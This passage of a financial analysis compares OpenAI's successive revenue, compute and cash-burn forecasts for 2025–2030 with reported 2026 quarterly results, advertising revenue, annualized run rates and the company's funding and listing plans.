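In spring 2025 OpenAI still expected to take in slightly more cash than it spent over these five years. The better-known figure from September 2025, $115 billion of cash burn, comes from the same forecast as the $69 billion, but it covers 2025 to 2029 and so leaves out the surplus expected in 2030. The February figure for 2025 to 2029 is $226 billion, including the $8 billion OpenAI actually burned in 2025. Even the February forecast is now too low for 2026, since OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

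All three forecasts show a surplus of about $40 billion in 2030, although forecast revenue for that year rises from $174 billion in the first to $284 billion in the last. The steady surplus looks more like a target OpenAI set in advance than a coincidence. Between September and February, OpenAI raised its 2030 revenue forecast by $84 billion but its surplus forecast by only $1 billion, so it expected to spend nearly all the additional sales. Investors would also have to cover another $111 billion of cash burn in the four years before 2030. The higher revenue is worth that money to them only if OpenAI can keep the sales after 2030 and spend less on growth.

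### $600 billion, $665 billion and $1.4 trillion

CNBC and Ghaffary put OpenAI's planned spending by 2030 at about $600 billion, while The Information put it at $665 billion. No report explains the difference. The $600 billion figure may be rounded, or the two totals may include different costs. If one total includes 2025 and the other doesn't, that would explain only part of the gap, since Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier, charged it $17.2 billion that year.

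Training new models accounts for nearly $440 billion of the $665 billion, according to The Decoder. That leaves about $225 billion for running models for users. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027, in each case more than the revenue it forecast for that year.

The $665 billion is spending, not cash burn. Customers would pay for most of it, and it is almost four times the cash burn forecast in February.

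Compute makes up 78% of the estimated $855 billion, leaving $190 billion for everything else. Muppidi and Holmes report in *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal* that OpenAI's revenue-sharing deal with Microsoft could have cost it as much as $135 billion through 2030, which is most of the remainder. That is 20% of $676 billion, which also supports the estimate of total revenue. Only $55 billion, or $11 billion a year, would be left for salaries, marketing and other costs. OpenAI spent $7.3 billion on marketing and administration alone in 2025, so either the plan was tight or OpenAI expected to pay some of its compute bill in something other than cash. A later deal reduced the payments to Microsoft by $97 billion.

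Wong reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected computing costs of more than $150 billion from 2025 through 2030. That figure probably covered only part of the compute bill, because OpenAI was already planning to spend about $604 billion in total, and it is hard to see what else would have cost $450 billion. Comparing the $150 billion with $665 billion can therefore make it look as if the plan more than quadrupled in five months.

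The $1.4 trillion figure comes from Sam Altman, who estimated in late October 2025 that this would be the approximate "total cost of ownership" of the roughly 30 gigawatts OpenAI had promised to take, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week*. The industry measures the size of data centers in gigawatts, a unit of electric power. In February, Futurism described the $600 billion as well under half of the original commitment and suggested that Altman had realized the company had taken on more than it could handle.

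The two numbers cover different periods. Altman wrote in November that the commitments ran "over the next 8 years," or until about 2033 (Bort, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR*). If spending rose by the same amount every year and totaled $1.4 trillion over the eight years, the first five would account for $583 billion. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz estimated yearly spending on $1.15 trillion of OpenAI's announced deals, and his amounts for 2025 to 2030 add up to about $650 billion. Both results are close to the February figures, and neither assumes a cut in the commitments.

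The numbers may also cover different costs. Building a gigawatt of capacity costs more than $40 billion, according to techpartner.news' *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale*, so 30 gigawatts would cost more than $1.2 trillion. Much of Altman's total is therefore the price of buildings and chips. When a partner such as Oracle pays for these and rents the capacity to OpenAI, OpenAI's spending by 2030 includes only the rent due by then.

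Some of the announced deals were not yet contracts. In December 2025, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company was still working on a definitive agreement with OpenAI, Fortune reported. OpenAI may have dropped or delayed some projects by February, but the $600 billion compute figure isn't evidence that it did. Its cash forecasts show that planned spending rose that winter, and by July it expected $856 billion of compute and infrastructure costs and $278 billion of cash burn from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

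### Gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of running the models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, against a target of 46%. On $13.1 billion of revenue, that left OpenAI with $4.3 billion instead of the $6 billion it would have had at its target margin. The cost of running its models quadrupled during the year, partly because demand exceeded expectations, so OpenAI had to buy costlier computing capacity at short notice.

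Two other measures of OpenAI's margin improved over the same period.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted gross margin | 40% | 33% |
| Gross margin calculated from the leaked accounts | 28% | 43% |
| Compute margin, paying users only | 52% (end of year) | 70% (October) |

*OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says* (Bergen, 2025) gives the compute margin, which counts only the cost of running models for paying customers. The 33% adjusted margin also counts the cost of serving free users, which PitchBook estimates at $2.9 billion. Without that cost, the adjusted margin would have been about 55%. The accounts may record some of the cost of free users as marketing, which would explain their higher margin, but no report confirms this.

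OpenAI was therefore making more on each paying customer while spending heavily on free users. That is less worrying than a general fall in margins, provided OpenAI can earn money from free users through advertising. PitchBook's estimate works out to a cost of about $3 a year for each of roughly 900 million users. If the cost stayed near that level, earning the $37 per user required to meet the advertising forecast would raise the margin considerably.

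OpenAI expected future margins of between 52% and 67%, after previously aiming for 70% by 2029. The plan depends heavily on margins rising from 33%. Assuming the 67% is for 2030, if the margin were still 33% that year, OpenAI would have about $97 billion less. Its expected surplus of $39 billion would become a burn of $58 billion, even with $284 billion of revenue.

### Whether compute produces revenue

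OpenAI defends its spending by arguing that more compute brings in more revenue. In January 2026 Friar wrote that the company's revenue "directly tracks available compute" and gave three years of figures.

| Year | Compute | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | more than $20 billion | at least $10.5 billion |

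At $10.5 billion in revenue per gigawatt, OpenAI would need 19 gigawatts to earn $200 billion and 27 to earn $284 billion. The higher figure is close to the 30 gigawatts that Altman had announced. Between the two forecasts, OpenAI made several large compute deals, including one for $250 billion with Microsoft and one for $38 billion with Amazon, according to Fortune. The revenue per gigawatt is consistent with two explanations for the higher forecast: OpenAI may have expected to have more capacity to sell, may have needed to show investors how it would pay for the deals, or both.

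Anything else at OpenAI that tripled each year would have tracked revenue just as closely. Revenue can also drive compute, and Epoch AI writes that rapid growth in revenue and funding enabled OpenAI and Anthropic to buy more of it. Compute and revenue probably each increase the other. OpenAI describes such a cycle in its announcement of the completed funding round (OpenAI, 2026), where more compute leads to better models and products, which bring in revenue that pays for more compute.

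Periods when capacity runs short are more informative because they show whether customers are waiting. OpenAI's rush to buy capacity in 2025 is good evidence that they were. But the company found the capacity, and although the shortage clearly reduced its margin, nobody has shown how many sales it lost. Friar also acknowledges that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage, and adding more at those times would only increase costs.

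The argument works best for compute that serves customers, because it lets OpenAI accept customers it would otherwise turn away. Training brings in revenue only if people will pay for the new model and competitors don't soon offer one as good. But serving customers is the smaller part of the bill. In 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research computing and $1.8 billion on running its models, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. In the February plan, too, running the models accounts for only about a third of the compute.

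Revenue per gigawatt can also change. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026) reported an 80% price cut on one of its smaller models but only a 20% reduction in serving costs, which lets the same budget handle 25% more work. Better chips can make up some of the difference, but revenue per gigawatt may not hold steady for the next five years, even though it did for three.

Advertising seems to account for most of the increase in the 2030 forecast, but it depends on compute less than OpenAI's other sources of revenue do. OpenAI needs computing capacity to offer ChatGPT free to 2.75 billion people, but whether advertisers spend $102 billion depends on how well the ads work and what Google and Meta charge for theirs.

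### The investors who received the forecast

OpenAI gave investors the February forecast while it was raising money from them. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment on 27 February, a week after the news reports. Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. The round closed on 31 March at $122 billion and valued OpenAI at $852 billion, including the new money.

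That valuation was about 65 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. It was 4.3 times the $200 billion forecast for 2030 and 3 times the $284 billion forecast, so the revision made the company look considerably cheaper at the same price. This gave OpenAI an incentive to forecast optimistically. It doesn't show that OpenAI inflated the numbers, and investors of this size can examine a company's plans in much more detail than newspaper readers can.

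Their decision to invest is still weak evidence for the forecast. Amazon and Nvidia, which provided about two thirds of the money, also sell OpenAI computing capacity and chips. As part of the deal, OpenAI agreed to use five gigawatts of capacity on Nvidia's systems. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost more than $200 billion to build. Nvidia could profit from selling those systems even if OpenAI's revenue fell well short of $284 billion. Senator Elizabeth Warren had questioned OpenAI's financing in a letter that January, describing its commitments as "a complex and interconnected series of partnerships."

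Amazon also protected itself by making $35 billion of its investment conditional on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The other $15 billion was unconditional. Investors other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank put in about $12 billion, including more than $3 billion from individuals who invested through banks.

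The round could not pay for the whole plan. OpenAI had about $40 billion in cash at the end of 2025, so the new money brought the total to $162 billion. Under the February forecast, OpenAI would burn $218 billion from 2026 to 2029. On that schedule the money would last until about the end of 2028, or the middle of that year without Amazon's conditional $35 billion. OpenAI would have to raise more before it could report full-year revenue for 2028, the first year in which the September and February forecasts clearly differ.

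In November 2025, HSBC estimated that OpenAI would be about $200 billion short of the funding it needed by 2030. OpenAI's forecast at the time showed much less cash burn than the one it gave investors three months later.

### "Just guesses"

Jim Chanos, an analyst known for his skepticism, suggested in February that OpenAI's projections might be "just guesses." Martin Peers quoted him in the April column in The Information that urged OpenAI to give up long-range forecasts. Peers admitted that his publication enjoys obtaining these forecasts because they make good stories, but he doubted that they helped OpenAI much.

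OpenAI's cash forecasts support the skeptics. In about a year, the company raised its forecast of 2028 cash burn from $11 billion to $47 billion and then to $85 billion. If its estimate for a year less than three years away can change that much, its revenue estimate for 2030 deserves little confidence. Its revenue forecasts for 2026 and 2027 were more stable, but the increase to $284 billion depends on later years.

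There are still practical reasons to make long-range forecasts. Data centers take years to build, and Friar writes that OpenAI has to commit to compute years in advance. Its suppliers need some idea of what it will buy and whether it will be able to pay. When The Wall Street Journal reported in April that OpenAI had missed revenue goals, shares in SoftBank fell nearly 10% and shares in Oracle, which has a $300 billion data center deal with OpenAI, fell about 5%, according to Roytburg (2026), in *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*. Investors also need the later years, because a forecast that stopped in 2028 would end with the largest loss and wouldn't show when OpenAI expected to start making money.

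Professional investors also know that forecasts are often optimistic, so they can discount them. For example, they could combine the February plan's spending with the September plan's lower revenue. Cash burn from 2026 to 2030 would then rise from $179 billion to $320 billion. But lower sales would reduce the cost of running the models. If that cost is a third of revenue, it would fall by perhaps $47 billion, leaving a burn of about $273 billion.

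OpenAI could reduce its cash burn further by building less. Friar wrote in July that technical and commercial milestones help determine when projects go ahead, and in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) that OpenAI judges each investment by the demand it can serve. Gene Munster, whose investment firm owns a stake in OpenAI, told Roytburg that OpenAI's compute contracts depend on the company's growth. This flexibility would protect investors from the worst losses, but if compute does produce revenue, building less would also lower sales. Reports on the February plan don't give the amount of spending OpenAI could cancel or the cost of canceling it, so outsiders can't tell how much burn would rise if revenue fell short.

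## Comparing the forecast with what has happened since

OpenAI is on course for revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, $5 billion more than it forecast in February. But the September 2025 and February 2026 forecasts had the same figure for 2026, so exceeding it is little evidence that OpenAI will bring in the extra $80 billion in 2030. Advertising, which seems to account for most of that increase, is behind its forecast. OpenAI's total sales also stopped growing in October and November.

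### Revenue by quarter

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth from previous quarter | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | about $5.7 billion | about 8% (estimate) | $9.3 billion |
| April–June | $6.7 billion | 18% | $12.3 billion |
| July–September | about $10 billion | nearly 50% | about $13.5 billion |
| October–December (expected) | nearly $13 billion | about 30% | |

The first-half figures come from Huxiu's *OpenAI营收增速放缓亏损扩大，万亿估值面临压力测试* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The second-half figures come from 杨's *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026), which summarizes The Information.

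Revenue for the first nine months was $22.4 billion, so OpenAI needed $7.6 billion more to reach its $30 billion forecast for the year. It now takes in more than $4 billion a month and probably passed $30 billion in late November.

OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter of 2026, up from probably about 8% in the first, but that was still slow for a company that hoped to more than double its revenue in a year. Most press coverage was negative, as in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026). Huxiu wrote that growth had nearly halved, from 35.7% in the first quarter. The 35.7% can't be right, because it would mean revenue of only $4.2 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, less than half of the $8.8 billion that OpenAI earned in the second half of that year. Revenue would then have fallen between the third and fourth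 quarters, while monthly sales were rising fast. Third-quarter revenue in 2025 was probably about $3.5 billion, since the $10 billion earned in the same quarter this year was almost three times as much. That leaves $5.3 billion for the fourth quarter, which puts growth in the first quarter of 2026 at about 8%.

Losses grew in dollars but shrank relative to sales in the third quarter. *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026) reports that the operating loss, excluding stock-based pay and other adjustments, fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. Gross margin fell from 42% in 2025 to 39% in the first quarter, according to Huxiu, while the February forecast required it to rise above 50%.

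### One burst of growth

Annualized revenue shows the changes of pace more clearly than the quarterly totals.

| Date | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion |
| February 2026 | about $25 billion |
| End of June | about $29 billion (implied) |
| Mid-August | more than $40 billion |
| End of September | about $50 billion |
| End of November | about $50 billion |

The June figure is calculated from Friar's statement that annualized revenue rose 70% between the end of June and the end of September (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*). Annualized revenue therefore grew about 17% in the four months after February, 70% in the next three months and close to zero in the two after that.

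Growth sped up in July, when annualized revenue rose more than 20%, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). Bloomberg's sources attributed the growth partly to coding software, subscriptions and advertising. Friar told staff that July had added more annualized revenue than the whole second quarter, according to 赵's *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话：7月一个月顶过整个二季度*.

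赵 also passes on an estimate that the total was close to $60 billion by the end of July. That estimate started from $42 billion at the end of June, which is far too high, since second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion is a pace of $27 billion a year. The August figure is also a little too high. A person with knowledge of it later told The Information that it included money from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to Azure customers, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April.

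### The stall in October and November

On 3 December The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company expected internally (summarized in Forlini 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). The Journal's sources blamed the reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Neither consumers nor businesses had raised their spending as much as the company hoped (박 2026, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*).

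GPT-6.2 can only be part of the explanation, because it came out in November and sales were already flat in October. Rivals were also improving, and OpenAI had cut prices on some models in July.

OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and that annualized enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter. This is compatible with the Journal's report, since the third quarter ended just before the stall began. OpenAI gave no figure for October or November that contradicted the report.

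Fourth-quarter revenue will probably be higher than third-quarter revenue even though growth has stalled. At a constant pace of $50 billion a year, OpenAI would bring in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third, because sales were still climbing through the summer. If OpenAI still annualizes by multiplying four weeks of sales by 12, the same pace would bring in about $13.6 billion. OpenAI expects nearly $13 billion, which is between those two figures and requires no growth after September. Forlini asked how OpenAI now calculates annualized revenue, and the company declined to say.

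Two flat months are weak evidence about 2030. Growth was also slow for twice as long, between February and June, and OpenAI's best quarter followed. Sales seem to jump when a popular product arrives and then level off, so any extrapolation from a few months is unreliable, including the optimistic ones people made in the summer.

### Missing a target while ahead of the forecast

If $50 billion is 20% below OpenAI's internal expectation, the company expected $62.5 billion at the end of November. In October it had told investors to expect at least $70 billion by the end of the year. Growing from $50 billion to $70 billion over three months at a constant percentage rate would have put it at $62.6 billion at the end of November, so the internal target it missed and the goal it gave investors probably came from the same plan. To reach $70 billion by the end of the year, OpenAI would have to grow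 40% in December, twice its growth in July.

The February forecast required a much lower revenue pace at the end of 2026. Multiplying the revenue forecasts for 2026 and 2027 and taking the square root gives a rough estimate of that pace, assuming steady growth between the two years. For the end of 2025, the same method gives $21.4 billion, which matches what OpenAI reported, using actual revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and $35 billion in 2026.

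| Yardstick | Annualized revenue needed at end of 2026 | $50 billion compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 forecast | about $43 billion | 16% above |
| Forecast reported in December 2026 | about $61 billion | 18% below |
| Goal given to investors in October 2026 | $70 billion | 29% below |

OpenAI is therefore behind its latest plans but ahead of the plan behind the $284 billion forecast. Reports of missed targets do not by themselves count against that February forecast, because OpenAI raised its targets after the summer. The revenue goals that the Journal said OpenAI had missed in April don't by themselves count against it either, because nobody has published their amounts.

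### Two different $70 billion figures

Within ten days, news organizations reported $70 billion as OpenAI's current annualized revenue and as its expectation for the end of the year.

On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown more than 70% since the start of the quarter and was nearing $70 billion. On 8 October, the Financial Times put it at almost $50 billion. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* says a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this was the September figure OpenAI had given investors. On 9 October, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by year-end, with most of the growth coming from businesses.

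Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributed the gap to the $70 billion figure counting sales through cloud partners gross instead of net. It was calculated that way because investors had wanted a figure comparable with Anthropic's.

Reports conflict on who did the calculation. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event, while a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. The Financial Times attributed it to OpenAI's investors. The Information's source traced it to one unnamed investor, who estimated it after hearing Friar say annualized revenue had grown 70%.

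Gross counting may not be the whole explanation. It would add $20 billion only if customers were paying OpenAI's partners at least $20 billion a year more than OpenAI receives from those sales. In 2025 customers paid Microsoft perhaps $1.5 billion for OpenAI's models. Partner sales may have grown very fast since then, but the investor may also have applied Friar's 70% to the wrong starting figure. Estimates of about $41 billion were circulating for June, and a 70% increase on that gives $70 billion. The same increase on $29 billion, the figure that fits OpenAI's quarterly revenue, gives $50 billion. The investor's calculation has not been made public, so either error, or both, could have contributed.

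The choice of figure can reverse a verdict on the forecast.

| | Starting from $50 billion | Starting from $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 revenue if sales stayed at that pace | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| Compared with the February forecast of $62 billion | 19% below | 13% above |
| Yearly growth needed for $284 billion in 2030 | 64% | 49% |
| Yearly growth needed for $350 billion in 2030 | 74% | 58% |

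The growth rates cover the three and a half years from the end of 2026 to the middle of 2030, when annualized revenue should be close to revenue for the year. With $70 billion in annualized revenue, OpenAI would beat its 2027 forecast without increasing sales, but with $50 billion it would still have to grow to reach it.

The $50 billion is the right starting point because OpenAI's forecasts also count revenue net. A gross figure for today should be compared with a gross forecast for 2030. If gross revenue is always 1.4 times net, the $284 billion forecast becomes about $398 billion, and the growth needed from $70 billion is again 64%. Gross figures are useful for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, and are misleading only when compared with OpenAI's own forecasts.

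### Advertising behind, businesses ahead

OpenAI expected $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026. ChatGPT's ads have since reached $3 billion in annualized revenue, which 박 also reports. These figures don't show that OpenAI beat the target, because the $2.5 billion is for the whole calendar year and the $3 billion is the annualized pace at the end of it.

OpenAI has not published its advertising revenue for the year. If annualized ad revenue rose in a straight line from zero at the start of February to $3 billion at the end of December, the year's total would be about $1.4 billion, 45% below the forecast. The actual total could be lower, since new businesses often grow slowly at first, or higher if the early months went well. To meet the forecast, OpenAI would have needed to average $2.7 billion in annualized ad revenue over those eleven months, which is hard to reconcile with the $2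 billion Friar gave for the period before the holiday season.

A shortfall of about $1 billion is small for a company with $35 billion of revenue, but it matters more for the revised forecast, which seems to depend mainly on advertising. OpenAI's best defense is that the advertising business is less than a year old and may be some months behind schedule. But the 2027 target of $11 billion is much harder to reach. It would require revenue to grow about 19% a month throughout the year, starting from an annualized pace of $3 billion that holiday advertising has probably raised.

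Sales to businesses, which more than doubled in the third quarter according to Mills, have made up the difference many times over. If businesses supplied half of the $50 billion in September, their annualized spending had risen by about $12.5 billion since June, compared with about $8 billion for consumers. This supports the part of the February forecast that covers business subscriptions and the API. Very little of the growth so far has come from the product that did most to raise the forecast.

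### The September 2026 forecast

OpenAI raised its 2030 forecast again in a presentation from July, which the Financial Times reported on 18 September.

| | February 2026 forecast | September 2026 forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2026 | $30 billion | $36 billion | +20% |
| Revenue in 2030 | $284 billion | $350 billion | +23% |
| Revenue, 2026–2030 | about $676 billion | about $840 billion | +24% |
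| Compute, 2026–2030 | $665 billion | about $856 billion | +29% |
| Cash burn, 2026–2030 | $179 billion | $278 billion | +55% |

The compute figures may not cover exactly the same costs, since the newer one also includes infrastructure.

In February, OpenAI raised its 2030 forecast by more than 40% and left its 2026 forecast unchanged. In the newer forecast, both figures are about a fifth higher. Revenue would grow about 77% a year from 2026 to 2030, compared with 75% in the February forecast. If OpenAI had raised only its 2026 figure, to $36 billion, and kept the old growth rates, its 2030 forecast would have been $341 billion. Stronger current sales therefore account for almost all of the increase to $350 billion, whereas the better 2025 result accounted for almost none of February's increase to $284 billion.

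A better year of revenue makes the newer revision easier to justify, but not the older one. The September 2026 forecast applies the growth rates OpenAI chose in February to that higher revenue, so a reader who doubted those rates has no new reason to accept them.

OpenAI now forecasts cash burn of $278 billion over the five years, which is less than the $305 billion it projected in May but $99 billion more than it projected in February. Stan describes the change since May as an improvement, and 鲍 takes it as a sign that sales were going better than expected. Adding revenue and cash burn gives total planned spending of about $1.12 trillion, up from about $855 billion in February. Each extra dollar of forecast revenue since February came with about $1.60 of extra spending, slightly less than in the previous revision.

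### $105 billion in 2027

An even newer forecast puts revenue at about $105 billion in 2027, three times the $35 billion OpenAI now expects for 2026. This figure has more support than the news agency report implied by calling it unverified. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) traces it to The Information, which cited people familiar with OpenAI's finances. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given investors the same forecast.

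OpenAI seems to have raised its 2027 revenue forecast by at least $15 billion in the second half of the year. The five-year total in the July presentation leaves $454 billion for 2027 through 2029 combined. If growth never speeds up from one year to the next, that total implies a July forecast of about $70 billion to $90 billion for 2027.

To earn $105 billion in 2027, OpenAI would have to grow about 11% a month from annualized revenue of $50 billion, finishing the year at an annualized $175 billion. Starting from $70 billion, it would have needed 6% a month. Its growth in 2026 averaged about 8% a month, including the rapid growth in the summer and the flat autumn. The February forecast of $62 billion for 2027 requires only a little more than 3% a month from $50 billion.

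The cash forecast depends on the same growth. The Information reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, compared with $25 billion and $57 billion in the February forecast. The two-year total has risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion, but the newer total assumes $48 billion more revenue. If 2027 revenue were $62 billion and lower costs for running its models offset a third of the shortfall, OpenAI would burn about $69 billion that year, not $40 billion.

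OpenAI could survive such a year. It had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, according to 박. 杨 reports that it burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves about $41 billion for the other three quarters, or nearly $14 billion each. At that rate, it would start 2027 with about $116 billion and end the year with $76 billion on its own forecast, or $47 billion if revenue were only $62 billion. The February forecast had it burning $85 billion in 2028, so in both cases it would need new funding during that year.

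### The delayed listing and the funding round

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June and had planned to go public in the autumn. It postponed the listing, citing growing public concern about the risks of AI. Some investors attributed the delay to doubts inside the company about whether the market would put a reasonable value on a business with such losses. OpenAI now plans to list in 2027.

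In the meantime, OpenAI has been trying to raise $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after lowering both figures. It has given investors more time to decide, according to Dina. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public below that valuation unless sentiment toward AI improves quickly. OpenAI also has no rating from the main credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

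In March, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation 3 times its forecast revenue for 2030. The new round would value it at $1.25 trillion, or 3.6 times the higher forecast of $350 billion. Investors who hesitate may doubt that forecast, but they may also prefer Anthropic, whose third-quarter operating loss was $567 million, or expect AI shares to get cheaper. The slow round is evidence that they won't pay OpenAI's price, but not necessarily that they doubt its revenue forecast.

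Two months is too short a time to conclude, as Landymore (2026) does in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, that OpenAI can no longer point to its growth to justify its losses, especially with revenue for the year up nearly 170%. But the flattening comes at a bad time for a company that has to persuade investors again within a year or so.

### Growth still needed, and early signs of trouble

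OpenAI's revenue would need to grow about 67% a year from $36 billion in 2026 to reach $280 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year to reach $350 billion. If 2026 revenue is $35 billion, as OpenAI now expects, each rate rises by about one percentage point. Reaching the $200 billion in the September 2025 forecast would require growth of about 54% a year from $36 billion.

Revenue in 2027 will change these rates a great deal.

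| 2027 revenue | Yearly growth then needed for $200 billion | For $280 billion | For $350 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (no growth from now) | 59% | 78% | 91% |
| $62 billion (February 2026 forecast) | 48% | 65% | 78% |
| $105 billion (newest forecast) | 24% | 39% | 49% |

The February forecast put OpenAI's 2027 revenue at $62 billion. If the company meets that forecast exactly, its revenue will still have to grow 65% a year for three years, from a much larger base, to reach $280 billion in 2030. The $280 billion forecast will look fairly modest if 2027 revenue is $105 billion instead.

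The first useful result will be annualized revenue at the end of March 2027. If revenue grows steadily and totals $105 billion for 2027, that figure would be about $68 billion. A figure below $60 billion would make the newest forecast very hard to meet but would still be compatible with the February one. To stay on track for the February forecast, annualized revenue would have to reach roughly $84 billion by the end of 2027, if the estimate of $115 billion for 2028 is about right.

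Advertising is a better test of the increase from $200 billion to $284 billion. To meet its 2027 target, OpenAI would need annualized advertising revenue of around $11 billion by the middle of that year. If the figure is closer to $5 billion, OpenAI will be about half a year or more behind a forecast that more than doubles in each of the next two years. Business sales could make up the shortfall, as they did in 2026, but in 2030 they would have to exceed their own forecast by tens of billions of dollars to do so.

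OpenAI could also fail while meeting its revenue forecast, if it did so by cutting prices or spending more than planned. Gross margin and cash burn would show this. A margin still near 40% at the end of 2027, or burn well above $40 billion despite revenue of $105 billion, would mean that the sales cost more than investors had agreed to fund. Outsiders may not see these figures until OpenAI publishes its listing documents, and any delay to the listing also delays the audited accounts that would settle most of these questions.
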